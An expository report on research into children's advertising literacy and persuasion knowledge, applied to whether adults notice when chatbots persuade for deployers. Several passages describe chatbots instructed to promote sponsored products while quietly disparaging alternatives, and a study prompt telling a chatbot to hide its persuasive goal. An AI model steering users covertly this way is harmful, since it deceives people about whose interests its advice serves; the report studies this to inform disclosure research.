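# What research on children's advertising literacy implies for detecting AI persuasive intent

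## What it means to recognize an attempt to persuade

Advertising literacy is the knowledge, attitudes and skills a person uses to recognize, understand and respond critically to advertising. Psychologists and communication scholars have studied it in children since the late 1960s, first with television commercials and later with games and online video. They mostly wanted to know at what age children understand that an advertiser is trying to sell something and to change their minds, and whether that understanding protects them. Similar questions now arise for adults, because a chatbot can recommend a product or argue for a policy on behalf of the company or campaign that runs it, and the user may not notice that it is doing so.

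Two invented cases show how much there is to notice.

A six-year-old is watching a cartoon when a cereal commercial comes on. In it, a bear in ski goggles slides down a hill of cereal and shares a bowl with two delighted children. When the cartoon resumes, the six-year-old wants some of the cereal.

An adult asks the chatbot on a sports shop's website for running shoes under $120 that suit flat feet. The shop has instructed the chatbot to favor one brand. The chatbot offers four pairs. It describes the favored brand's pair at length, explains why it suits flat feet, and mentions that the other three have inconsistent sizing or soles that wear quickly. The adult buys the favored brand's pair and thinks the advice was good, which it may have been.

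### Five things a person might know

The child and the shoe buyer could each know any of five things: that the message is advertising, that it aims to sell, that it aims to change beliefs or feelings, which tactic it uses, and that its content may be biased. A person can know one of these without knowing the next, though people often talk about "understanding advertising" as if they always came together.

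Advertising recognition means telling an advertisement apart from the content around it, which a child can do from superficial differences. *Report of the APA Task Force on Advertising and Children* (Wilcox, Kunkel and colleagues, 2004), a review for the American Psychological Association, describes young children who distinguish commercials from programs because commercials are funnier or shorter. Some researchers test preschoolers with a game in which the child keeps both hands in their lap during the program and puts them on a red square when an advertisement comes on. *Considering Children's Advertising Literacy from a Methodological Point of View* (Zarouali, De Pauw and colleagues, 2018) recommends such games because small children can show more than they can put into words. But a child could play this game perfectly without knowing why commercials exist.

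Selling intent is the advertiser's aim that someone buy the product. A child who doesn't understand this aim may think the commercial is meant to help. Tracy Westen, who ran a federal proceeding on children's advertising in the late 1970s, recalls in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* (2006) how one psychologist described a very young child's experience of a commercial with Tony the Tiger, the cartoon mascot of a sugared cereal. To that child, the tiger is a friend who loves children and wants them to eat the cereal so that they grow up big and strong. The child in this account understands that the tiger wants something, but not the commercial reason for it. Researchers once used the term "assistive" intent for this belief that a commercial is there to help. Smith (2024), in *Exploring Children's Advertising Literacy in the Contemporary Media Environment*, places the field's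 shift from "assistive" to "selling" and "persuasive" intent in the 1980s.

Persuasive intent is the aim of changing what someone thinks or feels, in advertising usually as a step toward a sale. It is harder for a child to recognize than selling intent, because the child has to think about how someone else is trying to influence the child's own thoughts or feelings. The six-year-old may know that the cereal company wants a parent to buy a box, but still take the happiness of the children on the screen as a plain fact about the cereal, without seeing that the company put the smiles there to make viewers feel a certain way. Adults can miss persuasive intent too. The shoe buyer knows that a sports shop wants to sell shoes, but may not suspect that the advice itself is meant to make one pair look best.

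Knowledge of tactics is more specific still. According to Wilcox and colleagues, the most common tactic in children's advertising is to associate the product with fun and happiness and leave out the facts; most cereal commercials did not even mention the main grain. An adult recognizes the tactic behind the skiing bear at once, but the one in the shoe shop is harder to spot because part of it lies in the remarks about the other shoes. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a similar tactic in a study where people chose an e-book with a chatbot's help. Some of the chatbots were told to promote a randomly chosen fifth of the titles. They praised these sponsored books, but they also attached caveats to the others and described them flatly.

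A person who knows that advertising is biased expects the advertiser to leave out whatever would hurt the sale, and reads the message with that in mind. Suppose a shop labels one pair of shoes "sponsored" and says that another pair has inconsistent sizing. The buyer knows that the label marks advertising and who profits from it, but may still accept the remark about sizing as neutral information because it concerns a different pair. Wilcox and colleagues count an understanding of advertising as mature only when it includes an awareness of bias. On their account, an adult who recognizes a commercial considers that the source has interests of its own, that it intends to persuade, that persuasive messages are biased, and that biased messages call for a different kind of reading. They also found far less research on when children come to appreciate bias than on when they recognize intent.

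The six-year-old and the shoe buyer fail at different points. The six-year-old can probably tell that the bear belongs to a commercial but has trouble understanding what that implies. The shoe buyer knows what advertisers want, how they flatter a product and why they leave things out, but doesn't use that knowledge because nothing in the conversation looked like an advertisement.

### Having the knowledge and using it

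Conceptual literacy is knowing what an advertisement is for, and it includes all five pieces of knowledge above. Attitudinal literacy is disliking or distrusting advertising. A person can have either one without the other. A child can find commercials annoying because they interrupt the cartoon, without thinking about anyone's intent, and an adult can understand a commercial completely and still enjoy it.

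Activation means bringing existing knowledge to mind during a persuasion attempt. Zarouali and colleagues give the example of a child playing an online game that a cereal company made to promote its product. At first the child simply enjoys the game. If the child then realizes that the company wants the good mood to make the cereal more appealing, the child sees the game differently and can reconsider the feeling. The child's general knowledge does not have to change for this to happen.

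Researchers call the stored knowledge "dispositional" literacy and its use on the spot "situational" literacy, but they have not always distinguished the two. Asking children what advertising is for measures what they have stored. Showing them a commercial and then asking about it comes closer to measuring use, although the question may prompt them to recall something that the commercial did not. Zarouali and colleagues complain that many studies treat these measures as interchangeable and that the field has no common definition of advertising literacy. They add a moral component, the ability to judge whether a tactic is fair. So when studies reach different conclusions about whether "advertising literacy" helps children, they may have measured different things.

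Researchers disagree about how useful conceptual knowledge is without activation. Rozendaal, Lapierre and colleagues (2011), in *Reconsidering advertising literacy as a defense against advertising effects*, argue that it helps little, because modern advertising works on feelings and children give it little thought, so they are unlikely to call up what they know. They propose counting the actual use of knowledge as part of literacy and adding attitudinal defenses such as distrust, which take almost no effort. De Pauw (2018), in *Children's Advertising Literacy*, was not convinced that children have to rely on distrust. In 12 group discussions with 60 children aged 9 to 11, he found that once adults had made them aware of a hidden tactic and its effect, they could reflect on it critically and judge whether it was appropriate. This is good evidence that children are able to evaluate such tactics,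 but weaker evidence that a child alone with a game would do so, since in the discussions an adult had already prompted them to think about the tactic.

The same distinction applies outside advertising, where the broader term is persuasion knowledge, meaning a person's beliefs about who tries to persuade them, why, with what tactics, and how to respond. The term comes from the persuasion knowledge model, which the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. Persuasion knowledge covers salespeople, politicians and relatives as well as commercials, so it is a more natural term than "advertising literacy" when a chatbot argues about tax policy and has nothing to sell.

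### Why the age of understanding became a policy question

Research on how young children understand commercials became a matter of policy because of an argument about fairness. In 1978 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed to ban all television advertising to children too young to understand its selling intent. Westen, who was in charge of the proposal, explains that the FTC may act against deception, which includes leaving out important information. The agency had previously stopped actors in white coats from selling products because viewers assumed that doctors were recommending them. A child who does not know that a commercial is a commercial has missed something more basic than an actor's profession. On this view, the advertiser deceives the child even if every claim in the commercial is true.

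The FTC dropped the proposal in 1981, but the argument lasted. In 2004 Wilcox and colleagues concluded that advertising aimed at children below the age of 7 or 8 is "inherently unfair" because it exploits their inability to recognize persuasive intent. Opponents argued that what the child believes hardly matters, since parents do the buying. Westen answers that the industry would not spend $15 billion a year on advertising to children if that were true, and that having a parent does not make it acceptable to deceive a child.

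The argument needs an age cutoff, which depends on what children are required to understand. The FTC's proposal used selling intent, while Wilcox and colleagues chose persuasive intent, which is harder to grasp. Also requiring children to appreciate bias could hardly lower the cutoff and might well raise it. The argument also assumes that adults recognize a commercial when they see it and that this recognition makes them more skeptical, which was a safe assumption for television.

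### Three questions about a chatbot

Embedded advertising, which is promotion built into other content such as a game, a video, an article or a chatbot's answer, challenges that assumption. De Pauw points out that these formats are often fun and demand a lot of attention, which leaves people with less motivation and mental capacity to think critically. Even so, a can of soda in a film is a distinct object that a viewer could learn to look for. Salvi and colleagues argue that a conversation lacks even that. People can scroll past a sponsored search result or block it with software, though many have trouble identifying advertisements even there. In a chat, the same model answers the question, picks the products and chooses the words for each.

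The deployer is the company or campaign that offers a chatbot to users and writes its instructions in ordinary language. The deployer's software sends those instructions to the model along with whatever the user types. The model bases its answer on both, but the user usually sees only the conversation.

*Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the first version of OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. Under those rules, the instructions of a developer (a company that builds on the models) take precedence over the user's when the two conflict. In the document's harmless example, a developer tells the model to act as a math tutor for a ninth-grade student. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI promises never to use these hidden instructions to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity in products that it runs itself, such as ChatGPT. The shop in the invented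 case would be a different deployer, so the promise would not cover it.

A user therefore needs to ask whether they are talking to an AI, whether someone is paying for or directing what it says, and what it is trying to get them to do. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others, though people often assume it does. A visitor to a car dealer's website can see that a pop-up called "Emma" is there to sell cars, yet may have no idea whether Emma is a person. Visitors who see a bank's logo on a museum's chatbot learn who pays for it, but not what the bank hopes they will do.

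Recognizing that a speaker is an AI is different from recognizing who is behind it or what it is trying to do. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults each talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Its instructions were to lead with new facts and evidence, and they included the line "Do NOT tell the user that your goal is to persuade them." Between 98 and 99 percent of participants in every group said afterward that they had talked to an AI, including the group that had seen no notice about it. All participants also had at least a hint of who was behind the chatbot, because the researchers presented the chat as outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy". Only one group saw the chatbot's aim and instructions spelled out. The intent in this experiment is the campaign's, as written in the prompt, so the experiment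 does not depend on the chatbot having any wishes of its own.

Four kinds of notice come up in research on advertising and chatbots, and they differ in which of these questions they help with.

| Notice | What it is | What a person can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| AI-identity disclosure | A notice that the speaker or author is an AI | Whether this is an AI, and nothing about its purpose |
| Sponsorship label | A notice that someone has paid for an item or message | That money is involved; the reader has to infer the aim |
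| Forewarning | A message before a persuasion attempt about what the attempt is for, or that it may mislead | The aim, or only a reason for caution, depending on the wording |
| Intent disclosure | A notice of what a chatbot is trying to make the user think or do, with or without the deployer's instructions | The aim, and sometimes the method |

A sponsorship label may leave a lot for the reader to infer. Salvi and colleagues suspect that shoppers can notice the word "Sponsored" next to a book and still not treat the chatbot's case for that book as persuasion.

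### Reading effect sizes and intervals

Experiments on these notices use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into a standardized mean difference, written *d*. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the intent disclosure reduced the chatbot's effect on opinions by 6.77 points on a 100-point scale. The standard deviation was about 27, so *d* is 6.77 / 27, or 0.25. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The 95 percent confidence interval around the 6.77 points ran from 4.36 to 9.19. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true difference. A narrow interval means a precise estimate. An interval that includes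 zero means that the data are compatible with no difference, but it doesn't show that there is none. The AI-identity disclosure changed participants' awareness of persuasion by -0.14 points on a 7-point scale, with an interval from -0.32 to 0.03, so it may have lowered that awareness slightly or done nothing.

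## Theories of how people learn to spot and resist persuasion

Persuasion researchers used to focus mostly on the persuader's choices, such as how to design a message and which spokesperson to use, and gave less thought to how audiences interpreted the message. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, objected that this work ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics, and how they use that knowledge to cope. Their model describes how a competent adult deals with a sales pitch. Developmental psychologists studied why children fail to deal with one, and some concluded that children often fail despite knowing enough.

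### The persuasion knowledge model

The model has an agent, who tries to persuade, and a target. Suppose the agent is a car dealer and the target is a customer. The dealer knows something about cars, customers and how to sell. The customer also has three kinds of knowledge. Topic knowledge is about the car, for instance that this make tends to rust. Agent knowledge is about the dealer, and may be only a stereotype such as "car salespeople are pushy" (an example from Kirmani and Campbell's chapter in *Frontiers of Social Psychology*, 2009). Persuasion knowledge is about selling, and in this model it also includes beliefs about how well sellers' tactics work and whether they are fair.

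Now the dealer mentions that another buyer is coming at four o'clock. The customer uses what they know to decide whether the dealer is trying to influence them. Agent knowledge may suggest that this dealer is honest, topic knowledge that the car is rare enough to attract a second buyer, and persuasion knowledge that sellers sometimes invent rivals to hurry people. The customer then responds, perhaps by asking for a day to think. People who have little of one kind of knowledge rely more on the others. In *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)*, data scientist Chen Xing points out that people who know little about a product rely more heavily on their persuasion knowledge. For example, a customer who can't tell a good engine from a bad one may still be able to recognize that the dealer is pressuring them.

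The model depends on what the customer believes, and that belief can be wrong. If the second buyer exists and the customer dismisses the remark as a trick, the customer has used persuasion knowledge just as fully as someone who saw through a lie. Kirmani and Campbell stress this neutrality about accuracy, which is reasonable in a theory of how people behave. But it means a study can show that people use persuasion knowledge without showing that they detect persuasion accurately.

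The customer had to learn at some point that talk of rival buyers can be a tactic. Friestad and Wright call this realization a change of meaning, in which a person who used to take a certain kind of remark at face value starts to see it as something agents do to persuade. Kirmani and Campbell give the example of a shopper who meets several salespeople who all stress how much they have in common with the shopper. After a few such encounters, the shopper may conclude that finding things in common is part of the job.

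A change of meaning can also happen partway through a relationship or conversation. Kirmani and Campbell had 36 business students log on to a website at least three times a week for six weeks and describe times when someone had tried to persuade them. One student wrote about being in eighth grade, when an older sister gave parties at home while their parents were away. The sister offered a cigarette and a beer, and the student felt flattered. The sister pointed out only afterward that the student had now taken part too. Students often recognized persuasion attempts by friends and family late because they weren't expecting them. In a shop, by contrast, many people expect a sales pitch as soon as someone asks "May I help you?"

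People can also learn about a tactic secondhand. In some studies that Kirmani and Campbell review, reading an article that described an action as a persuasion tactic led people to see it that way later. But this may not help them much, because people tend to think such tactics work on others and not on themselves, and someone who feels immune has little reason to resist.

Friestad and Wright use "coping" to mean anything a target does in response to a persuasion attempt, which need not be resistance. A car buyer, for example, may find the dealer useful in getting a car. In a 2004 study, Kirmani and Campbell identified 15 strategies that shoppers use with salespeople and other marketers. Some shoppers act as "sentries" who research prices beforehand, bring a friend who is better at bargaining, confront the salesperson or walk away. Others, or the same shoppers at other times, act as "seekers"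 who test whether the salesperson knows about computers, explain their needs and budget, and accept advice that suits their purposes. One shopper said of a saleswoman that "her goal clearly is to get me to make a purchase", and that she pursued it by being helpful, as one would expect.

People may even take persuasion as a good sign. When a company spends heavily on advertising, consumers tend to infer that its product is good, but if the spending looks excessive, they begin to wonder what is wrong with the product. So a researcher can't tell from a purchase alone whether the buyer failed to recognize the attempt to persuade or recognized it and wanted the product anyway.

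### When people become suspicious

Friestad and Wright thought of persuasion knowledge as "hovering in readiness", according to Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*. In *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge* (2000), Campbell and Kirmani doubted that it is always so ready. They proposed that people use it when they infer that someone's behavior may have a persuasion motive, and that this inference depends on the motive's accessibility (how readily it comes to mind) and on spare mental capacity.

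Their reasoning drew on research into how people judge one another. People quickly form a first impression from someone's behavior ("she's friendly"), then, with some effort, correct it for the circumstances ("but she works on commission"). Someone with a lot on their mind may never make the correction.

Campbell and Kirmani ran several experiments in which a salesperson flatters a customer. The compliment came either before the purchase, when the motive is easy to see, or afterward, when the salesperson seems to have nothing left to gain. Some participants played the customer, who has to keep up a conversation while shopping, and others only observed. When the compliment came before the purchase, both groups suspected a motive and thought the salesperson less sincere. When it came afterward, the observers were more suspicious than the customers, who tended to take the compliment as sincere.

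This may seem surprising, since the customer has more reason to be on guard. Campbell and Kirmani attribute the result to how busy the customers were, but vanity could also explain it, because people like to believe compliments. To test whether busy customers were just not thinking about motives, the researchers reminded participants of persuasion motives using material unrelated to the sale. Busy customers then became more suspicious. This supports Campbell and Kirmani's account, because the customers could doubt the compliment once they had a motive in mind. It doesn't rule out vanity entirely, since people being flattered differ from people watching flattery in more than how busy they are.

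When the researchers instead primed ideas unrelated to persuasion, even observers with attention to spare did not become suspicious. General reminders of selling tactics also did not have the effect that reminders of motives had. Apparently, a person can know many sales tactics and still need to think "she wants something from me" before that knowledge helps. These findings concern suspicion, not accuracy. A salesperson who compliments a customer after the sale may mean it, so the trusting customers were not necessarily wrong.

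Outside these experiments, many things can bring a motive to mind. Kirmani and Campbell's list includes rhetorical questions, a product that doesn't fit the plot of the show it appears in, an expensive option preselected as the default, and a price comparison that covers only some brands. Each of these looks slightly off. Without such a cue, even a watchful person may not notice the motive. In *Vigilant Against Manipulation*, Kirmani and Zhu (2007) compared people who focus on avoiding losses, who tend to be more alert to manipulation, with people who focus on gains. The two groups judged a brand alike when the signs of manipulation were blatant and when there were no obvious signs, and differed only between those extremes. When the researchers primed suspicion beforehand, the less watchful group reacted much like the watchful one.

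### Why children may know more than they use

Older theories explained children's trouble with advertising by their stage of cognitive development. The psychologist Jean Piaget held that children between about two and seven tend to focus on one striking feature and find it hard to imagine another person's point of view. From about 7 to 11, they can consider several features and viewpoints, as long as the subject is concrete. After that, they begin to reason about abstractions and hypothetical cases. On this theory, a five-year-old struggles to understand a commercial because the child focuses on what is striking on the screen and has trouble imagining the viewpoint of an advertiser who never appears.

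The marketing scholar Deborah Roedder John adapted this approach in a 1999 review of how children become consumers. In her "perceptual" stage, from about 3 to 7, children tell commercials from programs by how they look and mostly believe the commercials. In the "analytical" stage, from about 7 to 11, they understand persuasive intent and know that advertisements can be biased or misleading, but they often don't use this knowledge. In the "reflective" stage, from about 11 to 16, they also recognize particular tactics and become skeptical.

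John, then publishing as Deborah Roedder, had offered an explanation in 1981. She classified children by how they store and retrieve information. Children under about 8 are "limited processors", who have trouble using effective storage and retrieval strategies even with help. Children from about 8 to 12 are "cued processors", who can retrieve and use what they know if something prompts them. Older children and adults are "strategic processors", who do it unprompted. A nine-year-old who is asked whether commercials always tell the truth may well say no, but may not think of this while watching a commercial for a toy robot.

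In 2005 the developmental psychologists Louis Moses and Dare Baldwin gave a fuller account of this gap between having a concept and using it, drawing on research on theory of mind and executive functions. Theory of mind is the understanding of what other people believe, want and intend. Executive functions are the skills people use to control their own attention, thoughts and actions. Moses and Baldwin argued that theory of mind gives children the concepts they need to understand advertising, and that executive functions allow them to use those concepts.

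Moses (2009), in *Research on Child Development*, describes when children acquire each concept. By age three, they may understand that a marketer wants to sell something. Between three and five, they begin to see that a marketer provides information and that some of it may mislead. Between four and six, they may start to understand that the marketer is trying to change what they want or believe. They may not understand bias until they are six to eight.

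These are the earliest ages Moses would expect under ideal conditions, with simple advertisements and plenty of explicit clues. Kirmani and Campbell, by contrast, say people start considering underlying motives around 11. Both can be right if children are able to understand a motive years before they habitually look for one.

Executive functions mature much more slowly than the concepts do, developing through adolescence along with the prefrontal cortex. Moses describes several ways a child who understands advertising can still fail to cope with it. A pleasing sound or picture may capture the child's attention, making it hard to switch to something duller but more relevant, such as the price or a disclaimer. Information may also arrive faster than the child can hold it in mind. And a child who has followed everything and knows the claims are exaggerated may still grab the product in the shop.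 Moses thinks failures after age seven or eight are mostly of this sort. He doesn't think they stop at adulthood, since adults often fall for misleading advertising even though they know marketers are biased.

Some evidence suggests that understanding and self-control contribute separately to how children respond to advertising. In *Development and Persuasion Processing*, Lapierre (2013) studied 79 children aged 6 to 9 and their parents. Children with a less developed theory of mind were less likely to understand why television shows advertisements, and those with less developed executive functions asked their parents for more products. Moses and Baldwin's account would predict this pattern, but Lapierre warns against relying on the finding about executive functions, because he ran many statistical tests and some will look significant by chance. Asking for products is also only a rough sign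 of susceptibility to advertising. Hoek and colleagues (2020) likewise concluded that inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse or ignore a distraction, plays an important role in countering advertising effects.

In *Reconsidering advertising literacy as a defense against advertising effects*, Rozendaal and colleagues put less emphasis on maturity and argue that children give entertaining advertisements too little thought to call up what they know. They treat knowledge of advertising, the use of that knowledge while watching, and a critical attitude as three separate defenses. A school lesson on how commercials work could therefore improve children's knowledge without making them any more likely to use it while watching. A child who dislikes commercials may also come to dislike the product without reasoning about anyone's intent.

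### From concept to response

Together, these theories suggest that a person must first have the relevant concept, then notice a cue that it applies, recall what they know about it, and respond.

One of Kirmani and Campbell's examples of an uncertain motive is a friendly stranger who offers to buy someone a drink and may be working for the drinks company. Suppose a woman at a bar starts talking to a man, mentions a new gin she loves, and offers to buy him one. He knows that companies sometimes pay people to praise products in public, so he already has the concept of paid promotion. Then she names the brand for the third time, and the bartender hands over the drinks without asking for money. If he notices this, he has a cue that reminds him of what he knows about paid promotion, and he sees her earlier friendliness differently. He could then leave, ask her outright whether she works for the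 company, or enjoy the free gin and order his usual drink afterward. The last response would be a sensible use of his persuasion knowledge, even though the promotion would seem to an observer to have worked.

In a version without the cue, the woman names the brand once and pays like anyone else. The man knows as much about paid promotion as before, but he has no particular reason to think of it. The theories disagree about how well he will do.

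| Theory | Prediction for an adult who holds the concept but gets no cue | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion knowledge model | He sees no attempt to persuade him, so he judges the gin and the woman by what he knows about each | Anything that changes the meaning of her behavior |
| Campbell and Kirmani's two conditions | Busy talking, he probably takes her as sincere; a friend at the next table is more likely to wonder | Something that brings commercial motives to mind, or a break from the conversation |
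| Piaget's and John's stages | He has the reasoning ability he needs, so his age gives no reason to expect failure | Nothing further in the way of development |
| Roedder's types of processor | As a strategic processor, he should recall what he knows without a prompt | A prompt, if he turns out to need one after all |
| Moses and Baldwin's account | His mature self-control does little for him, because he doesn't see that the situation calls for it | A clear separation between marketing and everything else |
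| Separate defenses (Rozendaal and colleagues) | He is enjoying himself and gives the matter little thought, so his knowledge stays unused | A reason to stop and think, or a wary attitude that needs no thought |

Roedder's theory is the most optimistic about an adult buyer whom a shop's chatbot steers toward one brand of running shoes. But she was explaining age differences in responses to television, where the commercial break itself signals to older viewers that they are seeing advertising. If adults regularly miss persuasion that lacks such a signal but catch it after a simple reminder, then in those settings they too behave like cued processors, who use what they know about persuasion only when prompted.

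The wary attitude in the last row also has a limitation, because a man's dislike of advertising will not protect him if he thinks he is having a conversation. He would have to be wary of friendly strangers in general, which would sometimes protect him from gin promoters but more often deprive him of good company.

### Objections to the model

Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, argue that researchers have found effects that apply to traditional advertising but need more theory to explain them. They recommend considering dual-processing theories, which distinguish fast, effortless reactions from slow, deliberate thought. Campbell and Kirmani's experiments indicate that suspicion is slow and deliberate. But a shopper who has seen hundreds of "limited time" offers may distrust the next one without thinking. If persuasion knowledge can become that automatic,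 a busy person could still use it, at least against familiar tactics.

Advertising may also work through fast reactions. The debate about when advertising to children is fair usually focuses on the age at which they acquire persuasion knowledge, and Nairn and Fine use dual-process theories to question this focus in *Who's messing with my mind?*. If a commercial pairs a cereal with happy faces until the cereal itself seems pleasant, a child who can explain the commercial's purpose may still come away liking the cereal, and so may the child's parents. In that case, there would be no age at which children's understanding makes the advertising fair.

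*Implicit persuasion in interactive marketing* goes further and challenges the foundations of the model, citing a growing body of research in which older children were just as susceptible to advertising as younger ones. Such findings count against the idea that having knowledge is enough to protect people. They are less damaging to Friestad and Wright, who can reply that the older children had the knowledge but didn't use it.

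If researchers can attribute every failure to unused knowledge, no result could count against the model. To test it, they have to measure people's use of their knowledge separately from the advertisement's effect on them. Kirmani and Campbell note that researchers usually treat an inference about the agent's motive as the sign that people used their knowledge, and in practice this often means looking for suspicion. But Isaac and Grayson (2017) found in four studies, reported in *Beyond Skepticism*, that drawing on persuasion knowledge can also make people see a seller as more credible. A researcher who counts only suspicious thoughts would record these people as not having used their knowledge.

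Isaac and Calder (2023) raise a last objection in *Persuasion Knowledge in an Evolving Media Landscape*. They argue that the model has to include what people know about marketing in particular media, and the situational cues that activate this knowledge. A reader who doesn't know that newspapers sell articles to advertisers has no reason to look for the small label on one. Nobody has established how far such knowledge carries over from one setting to another. Kirmani and Campbell ask whether someone who has learned that salespeople play up similarities would recognize the same tactic in an advertisement, but they don't answer the question. Moses doubts that experience with one medium transfers quickly to another. The man at the bar at least knew that companies pay people to praise their products, whereas someone who has never heard that a shop can instruct its chatbot to favor a brand lacks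 both the cue and the knowledge it would activate.

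## Interviews and surveys on the age at which children understand advertising

The ages that Moses gives for grasping an advertiser's motives are a best case. Since the early 1970s, researchers have asked children in several countries what commercials are and why television shows them. Some concluded that children of two or three understand commercials, others that many twelve-year-olds still don't. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers counted as understanding and how they let the children show it.

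### Telling commercials from programs

The easiest thing to test is whether a child notices that a commercial is on. *The development of children's understanding of advertisements on television and the Internet* (Ali, 2008) reviews this work, most of which dates from around 1980. In 1982 Levin, Petros and Petrella showed children aged 3 to 5 a tape of short extracts from programs and commercials and asked them to say when they were seeing a commercial. The three-year-olds did better than chance, and the five-year-olds were right about 80 percent of the time. Butter and colleagues got a similar figure for five-year-olds in 1981, with commercials placed between segments of a children's program. Stutts and colleagues had children watch a Bugs Bunny cartoon and keep a hand on a red square for the whole of each commercial, which five-year-olds managed but three-year-olds did not. This task also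 takes patience, which may be why the youngest did worse at it than at saying when they saw a commercial.

Commercials are fairly easy to recognize on television. *Children's recognition of advertisements on television and on web pages* (Blades, Oates and Li, 2013) lists the cues that distinguish them from programs. Commercials have a voiceover or a jingle, a faster pace and different editing. They are short, run in groups and repeat several times a week. In some countries, including Britain, a separator marks the break. A child who has learned any one of these cues can do well at recognizing commercials without knowing what they are for. When Bijmolt, Claassen and Brus tested children aged 5 to 8 in 1998, 90 percent could tell the commercials from the program, but only 8 percent of the five- and six-year-olds could explain the difference in words.

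In 1988 Kunkel tested whether children could recognize a commercial that used the same characters as the program. He showed children Flintstones or Smurfs cartoons, pairing each cartoon with a commercial in which the Flintstones promoted a cereal and with one for a Smurfs cereal. Both the four- and five-year-olds and the seven- and eight-year-olds had more trouble when the characters in the commercial had just been in the program. So even on television, a seven-year-old's ability to spot a commercial depended partly on how different the advertiser had made it look.

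Esther Rozendaal, a Dutch communication scholar who led several of the studies discussed below, described her five-year-old son's understanding of advertising in *Reducing the Impact of Advertising to Children*, an interview on the podcast Your Parenting Mojo. Around Christmas, he began to announce that something on television was advertising. When she asked whether he knew what advertising was, he said no, it didn't matter, it was just fun. He could add only that he could put the things on his wish list.

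### What children say commercials are for

The boy's wish list fits the "assistive" view that commercials help the viewer. In 1974, Robertson and Rossiter interviewed children about why television shows commercials and separated assistive explanations from persuasive ones. They also set a demanding standard for awareness of advertising. As Ali summarizes it, a child has to tell commercials from programs, know that commercials come from somebody, know whom each one addresses, understand that what it shows is symbolic, and be able to evaluate and criticize the product. Wilcox and colleagues later required only that a child tell advertisements from programs and understand persuasive intent. Most studies of when children understand advertising test one or both of these abilities, so a child can pass without knowing, for instance, who pays for a commercial.

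Children showed little understanding of advertising when interviewers asked them open questions. In 1973 Ward and Wackman asked children aged 5 to 12 questions such as "What is a commercial?" They graded answers about entertainment as low, answers about information as medium, and answers about selling a product as high. When asked what a commercial is, two-thirds of the children aged 5 to 8 gave low answers and three-quarters of those aged 9 to 12 gave medium ones. Fewer than one in ten of the older group gave high ones.

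Later interviewers prepared better and got similar results. In 2002 Oates, Blades and Gunter showed children aged 6, 8 and 10 a cartoon with unfamiliar commercials for sweets and a fruit drink, and asked about the commercials the next day. About a quarter of the eight-year-olds and a third of the ten-year-olds gave answers that showed they understood persuasive intent. Chan and McNeal gave 1,800 Chinese children aged 7 to 12 a multiple-choice questionnaire. Guessing would have been right 20 to 40 percent of the time, depending on the question, but only children over 8 got more than half right on all the questions. According to Ali, no study that asked children to answer in words had found that more than half of those under 8 gave appropriate answers about persuasive intent. The agreement among these studies led Wilcox and colleagues to choose their cutoff.

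Research on children's advertising literacy does not always distinguish persuasive intent from selling intent. The best answer in Ward and Wackman's scheme was that a commercial sells a product, and Blades and colleagues credit children with understanding persuasive intent once they can say that advertisers want viewers to buy the product. Both answers show an understanding of selling intent as this report defines it. The Advertising Association's *Children and commercial communications* (2014), a literature review from the British industry body, puts "persuasive intent" and "commercial intent" under a single entry in its list of terms. A finding that eight-year-olds understand persuasive intent may therefore mean only that they know someone wants them to buy a product.

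### Wanting a sale and changing a mind

Carter, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Children's understanding of the selling versus persuasive intent of junk food advertising*, set out to distinguish children's understanding of selling intent from their understanding of persuasive intent. They recruited 594 children from ten primary schools in Perth, Western Australia, in every grade from pre-primary (ages 4 to 5) to Grade 7 (ages 11 to 12). The researchers showed the children a McDonald's television commercial, then assessed their understanding of its purpose by having them indicate a picture and by talking with them in groups of three or four.

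By ages 7 to 8, most children described the selling intent of advertising, both with pictures and in words, and by 11 to 12, 90 percent did. Awareness of persuasive intent rose much more slowly, reaching only 40 percent in the oldest group. Carter and colleagues concluded that children may remain vulnerable to television advertising until they are far older than people had thought.

The 90 percent figure is far higher than the fewer than one in ten whom Ward and Wackman graded highly at a similar age. Children may well have learned more about business in the decades between, but the question had also changed. "It tells you about new toys" is a reasonable answer to the question of what a commercial is, but Ward and Wackman gave it only a medium grade. Carter's groups had just watched a commercial and were discussing what it was for, which leads more directly to an answer about selling.

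The 40 percent figure may understate or overstate how many children understood persuasion. A child who says that McDonald's wants people to buy hamburgers has given a true answer that would satisfy most adults, and may see no need to add that the company first wants people to feel good about hamburgers. If many adults would also mention only the sale, some of the other 60 percent probably understood persuasion but didn't mention it. Carter and colleagues tested no one over 12, so the study doesn't show how often adults would have mentioned persuasion in the same discussion. The group setting could also have raised the figures, since a child can repeat what a friend has just said. The study does establish, with a large sample and two kinds of measure, that children understand the idea of selling years before they understand the idea of persuasion.

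*Comparing children's and adults' cognitive advertising competences in the Netherlands* (Rozendaal, Buijzen and Valkenburg, 2010) surveyed 294 children aged 8 to 12 and 198 adults aged 18 to 30. By about age 9 or 10, most children recognized commercials as well as adults did. But even at 12 they understood selling intent and persuasive intent less well than the adults. They came to understand selling intent first.

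"Adult level" here means whatever those young adults scored. If nearly all of them recognized selling intent, a group of twelve-year-olds could be right nine times out of ten and still fall short, so this result doesn't contradict the 90 percent from Perth. The ages are also approximate. *Reclamewijsheid in ontwikkeling* (2008), a Dutch-language article apparently based on the same survey, puts adult-level recognition at about 10 or 11, a year later than the English version does.

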